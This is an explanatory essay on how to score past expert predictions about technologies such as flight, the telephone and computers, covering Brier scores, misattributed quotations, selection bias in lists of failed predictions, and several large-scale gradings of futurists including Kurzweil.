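# How expert skeptics and enthusiasts of past technologies scored against outcomes

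## What is being scored, and how a forecast is scored

Scientists and engineers have often published predictions about what a new technology would or would not do, years before anyone could check them. Enough predictions about the aeroplane, the electric light, the computer and the internet survive to compare with what happened. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) already make this comparison, though usually with two or three famous quotations that support their side. A proper comparison requires a fair sample of predictions and a fixed method of scoring them.

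Powered flight shows why. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (*McClure's Magazine*, September 1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a flying vehicle able to carry even one man would need "some new metal or some new force". Four years earlier, the same magazine had printed the opposite view from Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, whose steam-driven models had flown in 1896. He thought the models had proved that mechanical flight was practicable, and he promised that "the great universal highway overhead is now soon to be opened" (reprinted in Library of America, 2013).

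Orville and Wilbur Wright's flight on 17 December 1903 counts in Langley's favour, but his own man-carrying machine had failed twice that autumn, the second time nine days before their flight, and decades passed before many people travelled by air. One pair of quotations is too little evidence to judge either side. The question is which side was better calibrated over many claims, meaning that its confidence better matched how often it was right, and how that should affect whom we believe now.

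A skeptic, on a given claim, is someone who predicted that a technology would not work, would come much later, or would matter little. An enthusiast predicted that it would work, come soon, spread widely or change much. These labels apply to single claims because the same person can be a skeptic on one and an enthusiast on another. Octave Chanute, an engineer whose glider experiments influenced the Wrights, was both. Within two weeks of the flight, Chanute (1904) accepted that the Wrights had succeeded and expected flying machines to become much faster than balloons. In the same paper, he ruled them out as commercial carriers because weight grows with the cube of a machine's dimensions and wing surface only with the square. He also predicted that they "will not materially upset existing conditions". Classifying him as a skeptic or an enthusiast overall would misdescribe his views.

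### Four kinds of claim

- A feasibility claim is about whether anyone can build the thing at all.
- A timing claim is about when someone will build it, or when it will reach a stated performance.
- An uptake claim is about how many people will use it, at what cost and for what.
- An effect claim is about what it will do to the economy, politics, war or daily life.

A forecaster can be right on one of these and wrong on another. Newcomb accepted that inventors might build a steerable balloon, but did not expect it to carry passengers and freight under ordinary conditions. Airships did carry paying passengers until the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, but they never became ordinary transport. Newcomb was therefore right about the feasibility of steerable balloons and roughly right about their uptake, but badly wrong about the aeroplane.

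A single sentence can also contain claims that score differently. Elon University's archive of early predictions about the internet includes several by Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab. In 1995 he predicted that video on demand would have replaced rented videocassettes by 2005. In 2005 Americans were still renting films, by then mostly on disc, from shops and by post. Streaming put the rental shops out of business some years later, so he was right about uptake but wrong about timing.

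One person's claims are not independent of each other. Newcomb doubted that a flying machine could be built, and added that even with a new metal or force it would carry only its owner. Someone who thinks a machine cannot fly has little reason to think hard about its passengers. Several wrong claims from one article may therefore reflect a single mistake, and ten claims by one author usually carry less information than ten claims by ten authors.

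### Hit rate, calibration and the Brier score

The hit rate is the share of gradable claims that came true, regardless of how sure the speaker was. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the claims come true. If a well-calibrated forecaster calls a set of events 80% likely, about 80% of them happen.

Meteorologists worked on how to score forecasts early, because they make many forecasts and learn the outcome within hours. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. When the forecast chance of rain was under 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which matched the forecasts well. When the forecast chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

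Good calibration is not sufficient for a useful forecast. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can announce 30% every morning, be perfectly calibrated, and help nobody decide about an umbrella. Brier wanted a single number that would reward telling the wet days from the dry ones as well, and that a forecaster could not improve by announcing something other than what he believed. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

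B = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

Lower scores are better, with 0 for perfect forecasts and 1 for the worst possible. Brier's original formula also adds the squared gap for the event not happening, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are exactly double, running from 0 to 2. In Brier's worked example, a forecaster made ten forecasts of rain, and it rained three times. The forecaster scored about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.21.

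If a speaker makes ten claims about a technology, each at 90% confidence, and seven come true, each hit adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each miss adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.07 + 2.43 = 2.50, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who claimed to know nothing and said 50% every time would also score 0.25, because the gap between forecast and outcome would always be 0.5. Claiming only 70% confidence on the same ten claims would have improved the speaker's score to 0.21.

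There is a general form behind this. For someone who always states the same confidence c and is right a share h of the time,

B = (c − h)² + h(1 − h)

The first term, 0.04 in the example, is the penalty for miscalibration. The second, 0.21, depends only on how often the person was right. The first term is zero when a person's stated confidence equals their real success rate, and overstating or understating that rate raises the score. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

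### The cost of near-certainty

Squaring makes confident misses expensive.

| Probability put on the event | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who gives an invention a 1% chance and then sees it work scores 0.98, about the worst score possible. But near-certain dismissal can still score well over many forecasts if few of the inventions work. Suppose a skeptic gives each of a hundred proposed inventions a 1% chance, and a more cautious forecaster gives each 10%. If one invention works, the skeptic's average score is 0.01, which is excellent and better than the cautious forecaster's 0.018. If ten work, the cautious forecaster does slightly better, with 0.09 against the skeptic's 0.098. If thirty work, the skeptic scores 0.29 and would have done better by giving every invention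 a 50% chance.

A skeptic's score depends on how many of the inventions they dismissed went on to work. Lists of famous wrong predictions don't show this number, because their compilers chose the entries for being wrong. An enthusiast who gives every invention a 99% chance of working is scored the same way, except that the score depends on how many failed.

### Why most historical claims allow only a hit rate

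Neither Newcomb nor Langley gave a percentage or a date, which is normal. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 report for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much from past forecasts reaching ten or more years ahead, because forecasters had rarely put numbers on their confidence. Without those numbers, a forecaster who got half their predictions right could be well calibrated (if they had been 50% sure of each) or wildly overconfident (if they had been 90% sure).

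Many of the forecasts were also too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but didn't say how accurate they had to be. Another from the same year predicted a central data store with "wide access", which came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Precise forecasts are much easier to score. One from 1972 put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370, so the forecast missed narrowly. But even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody collected the right figures. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but researchers found counts only for other years and had to interpolate.

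Hit rates also depend on how difficult the predictions were, since anyone can get a high hit rate by making safe ones. The psychologist Philip Tetlock partly avoided this problem by asking experts questions with a fixed set of answers, so that random guessing would get a known share right, such as a half or a third. Open-ended predictions, such as those in magazine articles, have no such baseline. A 50% hit rate on them could be impressive or dismal, and the only way to tell is to read the predictions and judge how surprising they were when people made them.

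The historical speakers left forecasts in words, which convey probabilities only roughly. In 1951 American intelligence officers warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent recalled that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent proposed a table that assigned about 93% to "almost certain", 75% to "probable", 30% to "probably not", 7% to "almost certainly not" and 0% to impossibility.

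Official bodies have since drawn up their own scales, which disagree. In *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's (ODNI) rules for American analysts, "likely" means 55–80%. It means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. Ordinary readers' interpretations vary more. The review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pooled studies that asked people to put numbers on such words, and found that "rare" averaged 10% and "very likely" 84%, with a wide spread around both. Because readers interpret the words differently, *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested 924 people on four ways of showing the American percentages alongside the words.

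Converting words into probabilities distorts a historical score less when the words are extreme than when they are moderate. Kent's table puts "impossible" at 0%, while the lowest step on the ODNI scale, "almost no chance", runs from 1% to 5%. If the event then happens, the skeptic scores between 0.90 and 1.00, which is very poor on any of these readings. It is therefore reasonable to count "impossible", "absurd" or "never" as 1%, and an equally flat promise as 99%. "Likely" covers a much wider range, from 55% to 90% across the American and European scales, and if the event fails to happen the score lies anywhere from 0.30 to 0.81. A Brier score based on such words would mostly reflect which probabilities the scorer chose for them.

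A scorer has to mark the sentence a person published, with its conditions attached, and not a firmer or softer version they gave elsewhere. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* set a report of a 1911 aeroplane journey beside Newcomb's older verdict that it had been completely demonstrated that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry men long distances through the air. Newcomb was more guarded in *McClure's*, where he at first declined to answer yes or no, and only later in the article claimed to have shown that a man-carrying machine needed a new discovery.

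### Grades and the scoring table

Each claim gets one of four grades. It is right if events matched it on any fair reading, and wrong if they did not. It is partly right if half of it held and half failed, or if a stated figure was close. It is ungradable if it is too vague to check, if the evidence is missing, or if its date has not come. The hit rate is the share of gradable claims that were right, so partly right claims count in the total but not as hits. This choice can matter a lot. A forecaster with four claims right, three partly right and three wrong has a hit rate of 40%, but would have 70% if partly right claims counted as hits.

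Seven columns give readers the information they need to dispute a grade. The confidence column records the speaker's own wording and includes a number only where the speaker gave one or used extreme wording.

| Who | When | Claim | Kind of claim | Stated confidence | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | 1901 | Carrying one man by air at will requires a new metal or a new force | Feasibility | "I have shown" (about 99%) | The Wrights flew in 1903 with wood, cloth and a petrol engine | Wrong |
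| Newcomb | 1901 | Flying from Boston to New York will be no quicker or cheaper than rail | Uptake | "hardly conceivable" otherwise | Aeroplanes became far quicker, but cost more than trains for decades | Partly right |
| Langley | 1897 | The highway overhead will open soon | Timing | Flat; "soon", no date | First scheduled aeroplane passenger line in 1914; mass air travel after 1945 | Ungradable |
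| Chanute | 1904 | Flying machines will not be commercial carriers | Uptake | "not to be thought of" | Airlines carry billions of passengers a year | Wrong |
| Negroponte | 1995 | The nation-state may go away | Effect | "may", no date | Nation-states remain | Ungradable |

The last row, from a magazine column that Elon University also archives, is an effect claim that cannot be graded. "May" is compatible with any outcome, and the claim has no date by which the effect should have appeared. Langley's "soon" has the same problem to a lesser degree.

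Grades for many claims together give a base rate, which is how often something happens in a relevant group of past cases, called the reference class. People often disagree mainly about which class to use, as Newcomb recognized. Optimists about flight reasoned from the steamship and the telegraph that invention overcomes most obstacles. Newcomb answered that flight belonged with "a wonder long sought and never found", like squaring the circle, which mathematicians had pursued for thousands of years before proving it impossible.

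## Misquotation and selection in lists of failed predictions

A list of famous wrong predictions can't show how often skeptics were wrong, though people who want that rate usually start from one. Such a list contains only predictions that failed, and several of the best-known quotations are inaccurate or invented.

### Six famous quotations

The best documented of the six is a remark about the telephone by William Preece, an electrician at the British Post Office. He supposedly said that "the Americans have need of the telephone, but we do not", because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. Scientific American's *Use It Better*, a column of bad technology predictions, dates the remark to 1876, but Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*, an online guide, dates it to 1878.

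Preece actually spoke on 2 May 1879, to a committee of the House of Commons, and Futility Closet's *Hello?* (2009) reprints the exchange. Asked whether the public would adopt the telephone widely, he said "I think not." Asked whether it would do as well in Britain as in America, he said he thought the American reports were "a little exaggerated", and that Americans needed the telephone more because Britain had a "superabundance of messengers, errand boys, and things of that kind".

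Preece therefore made two hedged claims. The first was wrong, but the second, that the telephone would matter less in Britain than in America, held for decades. The popular version merges them into one unhedged statement, which would change his score. If its "we do not" means a 1% chance, he scores 0.98. His "I think not" is closer to the "probably not" in Kent's table, at 30%, which scores 0.49. The telephone was also a side issue that day. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament's proceedings, the committee's task was to consider whether towns should be allowed to adopt electric lighting.

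Simon Newcomb is supposed to have said in 1902 that flight by heavier-than-air machines "is unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". *Simon Newcomb Quotes*, on the quotation site Today in Science History, reports that people always quote this line without a source. Newcomb did publish similar doubts, always about machines built with known materials and forces. Grading him only on the unsourced line leaves out what he wrote in October 1903, that the twentieth century would "quite likely" see the discovery of natural forces that would let people fly between continents faster than a bird.

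The physicist Lord Kelvin supposedly declared in 1895 that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible". Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* lists this as a misquotation with "no known authentic source in these words". The nearest genuine text is a private letter of December 1896, in which he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. The letter is about as dismissive, so the misquotation hardly affects his grade, but it does show how little such quotations are checked. MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics site, prints the unsourced line directly above the genuine letter. Futility Closet's *Three Strikes* also says Kelvin called X-rays a hoax in 1883, twelve years before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them.

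Nobody has found an original source for the remark, attributed to Thomas Watson of IBM in 1943, that there was a world market for about five computers. Kevin Maney, who wrote a biography of Watson, searched his speeches and papers without success. A German magazine printed a version in 1965, set in the early 1950s. The quotation editor Shapiro found no English version earlier than one in a 1981 book of mistaken predictions (*Did I.B.M. Really See a World Market “For About Five Computers”?*). IBM traces the story to Watson's son, who told stockholders in 1953 that the company had shown plans for one model, the 701, to about 20 firms. It had expected five orders and got 18. That was a poor sales forecast, but it covered only one model, which rented for at least $12,000 a month. Other people did make forecasts like the one attributed to Watson. In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, head of Britain's National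 Physical Laboratory, thought it "very possible" that one machine could handle every problem the country had.

Ken Olsen, who co-founded the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), supposedly told a convention in 1977 that nobody had any reason to keep a computer at home. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, traced the quotation to *The Experts Speak*, a 1984 collection of failed predictions. The book's footnote cites only a 1982 interview with David Ahl, who had proposed that DEC sell personal computers. The plan failed because Olsen opposed it. A magazine account from October 1984 says Olsen made the remark at the company meeting where Ahl presented that plan. The evidence for the quotation is therefore one disappointed colleague's memory, and it is unclear which occasion he was remembering.

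Olsen said in 2000 that he had kept computers at home almost from the start. He had objected to a computer that ran the household and, for example, tracked what people took from the refrigerator at night. The fact-checking site Snopes accepts both the 1977 speech and this reading of it. The explanation is plausible, but Olsen gave it more than twenty years later and had an obvious interest in it. O'Toole also found a prediction that belongs much more clearly on a list of errors. In *Business Week* in 1983, Olsen predicted that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business" because users wanted to share files. This was a clear claim about uptake, and it was wrong, though O'Toole had seen it only in an online extract and had not checked it against the printed page. TechRadar, however, has run the line about the home as a quote of the day.

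The sixth quotation is from a memo in which the telegraph company Western Union supposedly rejected Alexander Graham Bell's telephone in 1876. It circulates in a long version, which calls Bell's plan "idiotic on the face of it", and as a single sentence about the telephone's "many shortcomings". Wondermark's *True Stuff* concludes that someone fabricated the long version. It first appeared in print in 1968, in an engineering journal, and its author had combined two texts circulating among Boston engineers. It is addressed to Chauncey Depew as the company's president, but Depew was a railway lawyer. The single sentence does not appear in the long version, and the lists give its source only as "internal memo".

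Western Union probably did turn Bell down, but it did not ignore the telephone. In his 1924 memoir, Depew recalled asking William Orton, the company's actual president, whether to invest in Bell's patent. Orton called the device a toy and added that, if it had any value, Western Union owned an earlier patent. The company bought up rival patents, hired Thomas Edison to design a better telephone, and was soon producing its own. Orton also detested Bell's main backer, who had campaigned against Western Union for years, so his advice to a potential investor is poor evidence of what he expected. Wolff (1976), in *Innovation*, judged that the refusal "wasn't so ridiculous after all", but still treated it as a missed chance.

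A scorer can grade Preece from a transcript, and Newcomb and Kelvin from other things they wrote. Of the other three quotations, the Watson and Western Union lines must be excluded, and Olsen's is too uncertain to grade. The mistakes mostly make the speaker look worse, because people who retell a remark drop its hedges and attribute it to someone more famous. A quotation's appearance in several lists is not further evidence that it is accurate. A university handout, *Spectacularly incorrect predictions made by smart(?) people*, prints the Preece, Newcomb, Watson and Olsen lines but cites only four other lists, one of them the Scientific American column.

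### What the lists leave out

The way entries are selected for these lists is a bigger problem than misquotation. Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky's *The Experts Speak* contains a couple of thousand expert errors, according to its Penguin Random House page. *Navasky's Satire*, by the campaigner Ralph Nader, says that Navasky set up a mock "Institute of Expertology" and invited the public to send it examples of failed expertise. Because he collected only failures, the book doesn't show how many predictions the errors were drawn from.

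Suppose expert skeptics dismiss 100 proposed inventions and 90 of the inventions fail, a hit rate of 90%. If a compiler publishes only the ten wrong dismissals, a reader who treats the list as a representative sample will conclude that skeptics are always wrong. Skeptics with very different hit rates could have produced the same list.

| Dismissals made | Dismissals that proved wrong | Entries on the list | True hit rate | Hit rate on the list |
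|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 99% | 0% |

A milder bias still does a lot of damage. Let h be the true hit rate, r the chance that a right claim gets onto the list, and w the chance that a wrong one does. The hit rate a reader sees is

hr / (hr + (1 − h)w)

Suppose skeptics made 100 dismissals, of which 90 were right and ten were wrong. If a compiler keeps all ten wrong dismissals but only nine of the right ones, the skeptics' hit rate appears to be 47% instead of 90%. The list gives the true rate only if the compiler keeps the same fraction of the right dismissals as of the wrong ones.

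Most of this selection happens before anyone starts compiling a list. Later readers may look up who wrongly dismissed the aeroplane or the telephone, but a correct dismissal usually concerns a machine that nobody built or that soon disappeared, so they have never heard of it and have no reason to look up its doubters.

Selective quotation makes skeptics look worse than their records and enthusiasts look better. Suppose a skeptic predicts that 100 inventions will fail, an enthusiast predicts that all of them will succeed, and ten work. The skeptic was right 90 times and the enthusiast ten times, but the ten that worked are the ones everybody now uses, and an enthusiast with books or consulting to sell has good reason to mention them. Alvin and Heidi Toffler's *The Third Wave*, for example, has a reputation for foreseeing the information age. Caslon Analytics points out that their earlier *Future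 Shock* (1970) predicted that much of the population would live on the ocean floor or in floating cities by 2000, and mentioned computers only a dozen times, in passing.

Some compilers also include failed promises. Caslon Analytics quotes the chemist Frederick Soddy, who in 1908 expected atomic power to "thaw the frozen poles", and an American government office that in 1981 expected email to put two-thirds of postal workers out of work by 2000. But eighteen of the twenty entries in the university handout are dismissals, and the other two are failed promises. That ratio reflects what people find funny as much as how often each side was wrong. A list with equal numbers from each side would still leave out everyone's correct predictions.

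### Hindsight

Knowing the outcome also changes how a reader judges a prediction. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to judge from it how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. This tendency to see a known outcome as having been more likely all along is called hindsight bias.

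Hindsight bias can't affect a Brier score if the speaker stated a probability, but it affects the result when a scorer has to interpret vague wording or judge how surprising a prediction was at the time. Someone who has flown many times will find it hard to see that Newcomb's doubts about flight may have been reasonable in 1901. The same bias makes the backers of a failed technology look more gullible than they were.

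Forecasters also misremember their own predictions. According to Collins, many of the experts in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Tetlock could tell because he had the original figures. Nobody has a similar record to check Olsen's account of what he meant, or Depew's memory of a conversation almost fifty years earlier, so a scorer should give both less weight than anything written at the time.

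### Fair samples

A scorer can avoid selection bias by choosing which claims to grade with a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. The claims that fit the rule form the sampling frame, and the scorer grades all of them or a random sample.

One way to reduce selection bias is to choose the people before looking at their predictions. *How accurate are the experts on TV?* (2012) describes how Tetlock collected predictions from experts, waited for events, and published the results some twenty years later. A historian can't wait for events that have already happened, but can choose people by their office or by an occasion, such as the House of Commons inquiry that questioned Preece. Its *Report from the Select Committee on Lighting by Electricity* runs to 249 pages and includes the minutes of evidence. Grading every witness on electric light would bring in people whom no one has had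 reason to quote since 1879.

Another method is to read everything a person published on the subject and grade every claim in it. This would pick up Newcomb's forecast of flight between continents along with his doubts. It corrects the choice of claims but not the choice of people, so it doesn't help if the scorer chose the person for a famous blunder. The two methods work best together.

The third is to use a collection that somebody assembled before the outcomes were known, or at least without regard to them. Elon University's archive of early internet predictions is useful because it includes correct predictions as well as wrong ones. But old collections also have gaps, because people who think an invention is hopeless often don't bother to write about it. Kelvin gave his view of flying machines in that 1896 letter only because he was declining to join the Aeronautical Society. If skeptics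 of an invention that failed wrote nothing, their correct predictions can't be counted, so even a careful sample of published claims may understate how often skeptics were right.

The choice of questions also affects the score. Econlib (2005) objected that Tetlock had tested experts on controversial questions, not on those where their field had reached a consensus, and that his results were therefore weak evidence of how reliable experts are on their core findings. Similarly, magazines asked astronomers about airships because the answer was in dispute, so a hit rate from such articles applies only to disputed inventions.

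## Large-scale scorings of technology forecasts

Several researchers have graded hundreds of technology forecasts, mostly chosen by rules unrelated to their outcomes. Hit rates for well-known futurists range from near zero to 86%. Much of that spread comes from disagreement among graders, who have reached opposite verdicts on the same author and sometimes on the same sentence.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

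In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned forecaster, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had a panel grade the whole list.

The panel's eight experts, from industry and universities, independently rated each forecast 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"). According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This rule could reject a forecast that most of the panel thought had come true. If six experts said "Okay" and two said "Not Yet", for example, the average would be 2.25.

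About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included the business use of computers and satellite television broadcast directly to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with at most 50% in each of the other eight fields.

It is hard to say whether 45% is a good score, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely they thought each innovation was. Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to judge. They wrote that they would probably accept "about 90-95 per cent" of the list, which might only mean that they found most of it plausible. But they then listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", a probability of roughly 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have considered each of the original hundred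 more than 83% likely.

A forecaster who says 90% every time and is right 45% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.45. Saying 83% would score 0.39, and saying 65%, the lowest figure Muehlhauser considers for Kahn and Wiener's wording, would score 0.29. Saying 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. So Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on any of these readings. In the book, they disclaim any attempt to predict particular aspects of the future, but Muehlhauser takes that disclaimer to apply to the broad scenarios and not to the list.

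### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, reports how the research group Arb graded the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, who hired Arb, wanted to test people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for having been right about it. He chose these three because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction.

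Arb gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them for predictions by pattern-matching and by hand. Contractors helped mark each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Arb also offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they got corrected.

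| Predictions for 30 or more years ahead | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous group | Hit rate with it in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky uses the higher figures and rounds Heinlein's up to "closer to 35%". The proper hit rate lies somewhere between the last two columns, because near misses should count as misses and claims too ambiguous to score should be excluded.

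Arb also rated how difficult each prediction had been:

1. already generally known
2. the consensus among experts
3. speculative, but in line with existing trends
4. above the trend, or oddly detailed
5. prescient, with no trend to go on

On predictions rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, Asimov was right on 10 of 21 and Clarke on 14 of 24, so easy predictions don't explain either man's record. Heinlein was right on one of 17. The graders guessed at difficulty decades later, so hindsight bias may have led them to rate some correct predictions as easier than they were, which would make these figures slightly too low.

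The three writers predicted technical capabilities more accurately than they predicted how technology would interact with the economy or culture. They were right in 110 of 216 predictions (51%) about capabilities and 61 of 173 (35%) about these interactions, and each writer shows the same gap. In 1964 Asimov correctly expected that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their telephones, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

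### Kurzweil and other futurists

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made hundreds of dated predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded the 147 predictions for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct" because he expected those 12 to come true within a year or two. These two categories made up 86% of the total. He rated 17 more partially correct and three wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had earlier claimed that 102 of 108 predictions fell into the first two categories.

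Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine online volunteers gave 531 ratings on a five-step scale from "true" to "false". Armstrong's instructions allowed the predictions until 2011 to come true, told graders not to resolve ambiguity in Kurzweil's favour, and did not penalise trivial predictions. Another group of volunteers, recruited through a different site, gave harsher ratings. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements, all about lifelike virtual presence, and rated them false. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

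Also in 2022, the programmer Dan Luu graded the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, using the list to avoid choosing them for their records. He graded their predictions as written and gave Kurzweil a score of 7%.

| Grader | Sample | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions for 2009 | Correct, or expected within a year or two | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | True or weakly true by 2011 | 42% |
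| Second group of volunteers | The same statements, less one | True or weakly true by 2011 | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 statements about 2019 | True or weakly true | About 24% |
| Luu | 59 predictions, mostly for 2019 | Every part true, on time | 7% |

Of the others on the list, the business writer Patrick Dixon scored highest, at 10%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% on the first part of his 1997 book *Visions*. Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller and Gerard O'Neill had made few predictions that had come due, and Luu found none of them correct. Most predictions by John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler were too vague to grade.

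For contrast, Luu added some people he remembered as having done well, a selection method he acknowledged was biased. The programmer Steve Yegge got half of his nine predictions from 2004 right. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. Luu attributed the difference largely to how well people knew their subject, though a comparison group picked for its success can't establish that.

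### Method, horizon and field

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts made with quantitative methods were more accurate than those made with qualitative methods, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

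They also found that forecasts based on consulting experts described the most events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods better predicted when events would happen. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so premature optimism is not a general rule, even if it describes Kurzweil.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti's *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018) scored forecasts from the 1990s about military technology around 2020. They judged overall accuracy to be high, and found that forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects. This matches Albright's result for computing. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than others, though they couldn't tell why from their data.

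Albright asked whether the reason might be Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. A steady trend helps forecasters predict chips, but it helps less in predicting what people will buy. Dixon correctly expected telephone lines to become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. Most of Kurzweil's predictions were also about computing, and his graders still found many of them false.

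### Why graders disagree

Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% differ partly because the two men graded different predictions. Luu used a list on Wikipedia because Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited it in support of the 86%. Kurzweil's count covered only predictions for 2009, while most of those Luu graded were for 2019. Armstrong's volunteers also found a much worse record for 2019 than for 2009.

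Much of the remaining difference in scores comes from how strictly the graders read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to books. He graded this "essentially correct", pointing to small music players and a computer worn on the wrist. Luu marked a version of the same prediction wrong because it joined the sizes with "and", and only the book-sized computers were in use.

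Counting a prediction as correct only if every part comes true lowers scores quickly. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 60% chance of being right, a grader who scores the parts separately would report 60% accuracy, while one who scores the whole sentence would report 22%. Scoring parts separately can also lower a forecaster's score. Armstrong's volunteers graded a run of statements that all depended on convincing virtual reality, so one mistaken assumption produced several misses.

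Numerical forecasts that nearly come true are similarly hard to score. Kurzweil predicted that people would have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He counted the processors in a person's phone, camera, music player and desk equipment, got "close to a dozen", and again rated his prediction "essentially correct". Counting a phone as one computer would give a much lower total.

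Kurzweil objects when critics dismiss predictions that come true a few years late. He had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and one critic called the prediction laughably wrong, though IBM was building such a machine to start work in 2012. Kurzweil says his critics had expected his predictions to take decades or centuries, or never to come true at all, not to come true a few years late. He makes the same argument about his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. If a computer passed in 2033, Kurzweil would lose the bet but regard his vision as "essentially correct".

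Kurzweil is right that a late success refutes anyone who said "never", but it doesn't make his published date right. His supercomputer prediction was right about feasibility and wrong about timing. If the 12 late predictions aren't counted as correct, his own score for 2009 falls from 86% to 78%. Lateness therefore explains little of his disagreement with Armstrong's volunteers, who had already allowed him two extra years.

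Vague wording probably explains more. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. Most readers in 1999 would surely have pictured something sewn in. In the 2020 exercise, the volunteers disagreed most about a statement that computation would be "everywhere", so that a student without a computer would "rarely" be a problem. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7, out of a possible maximum of 2.

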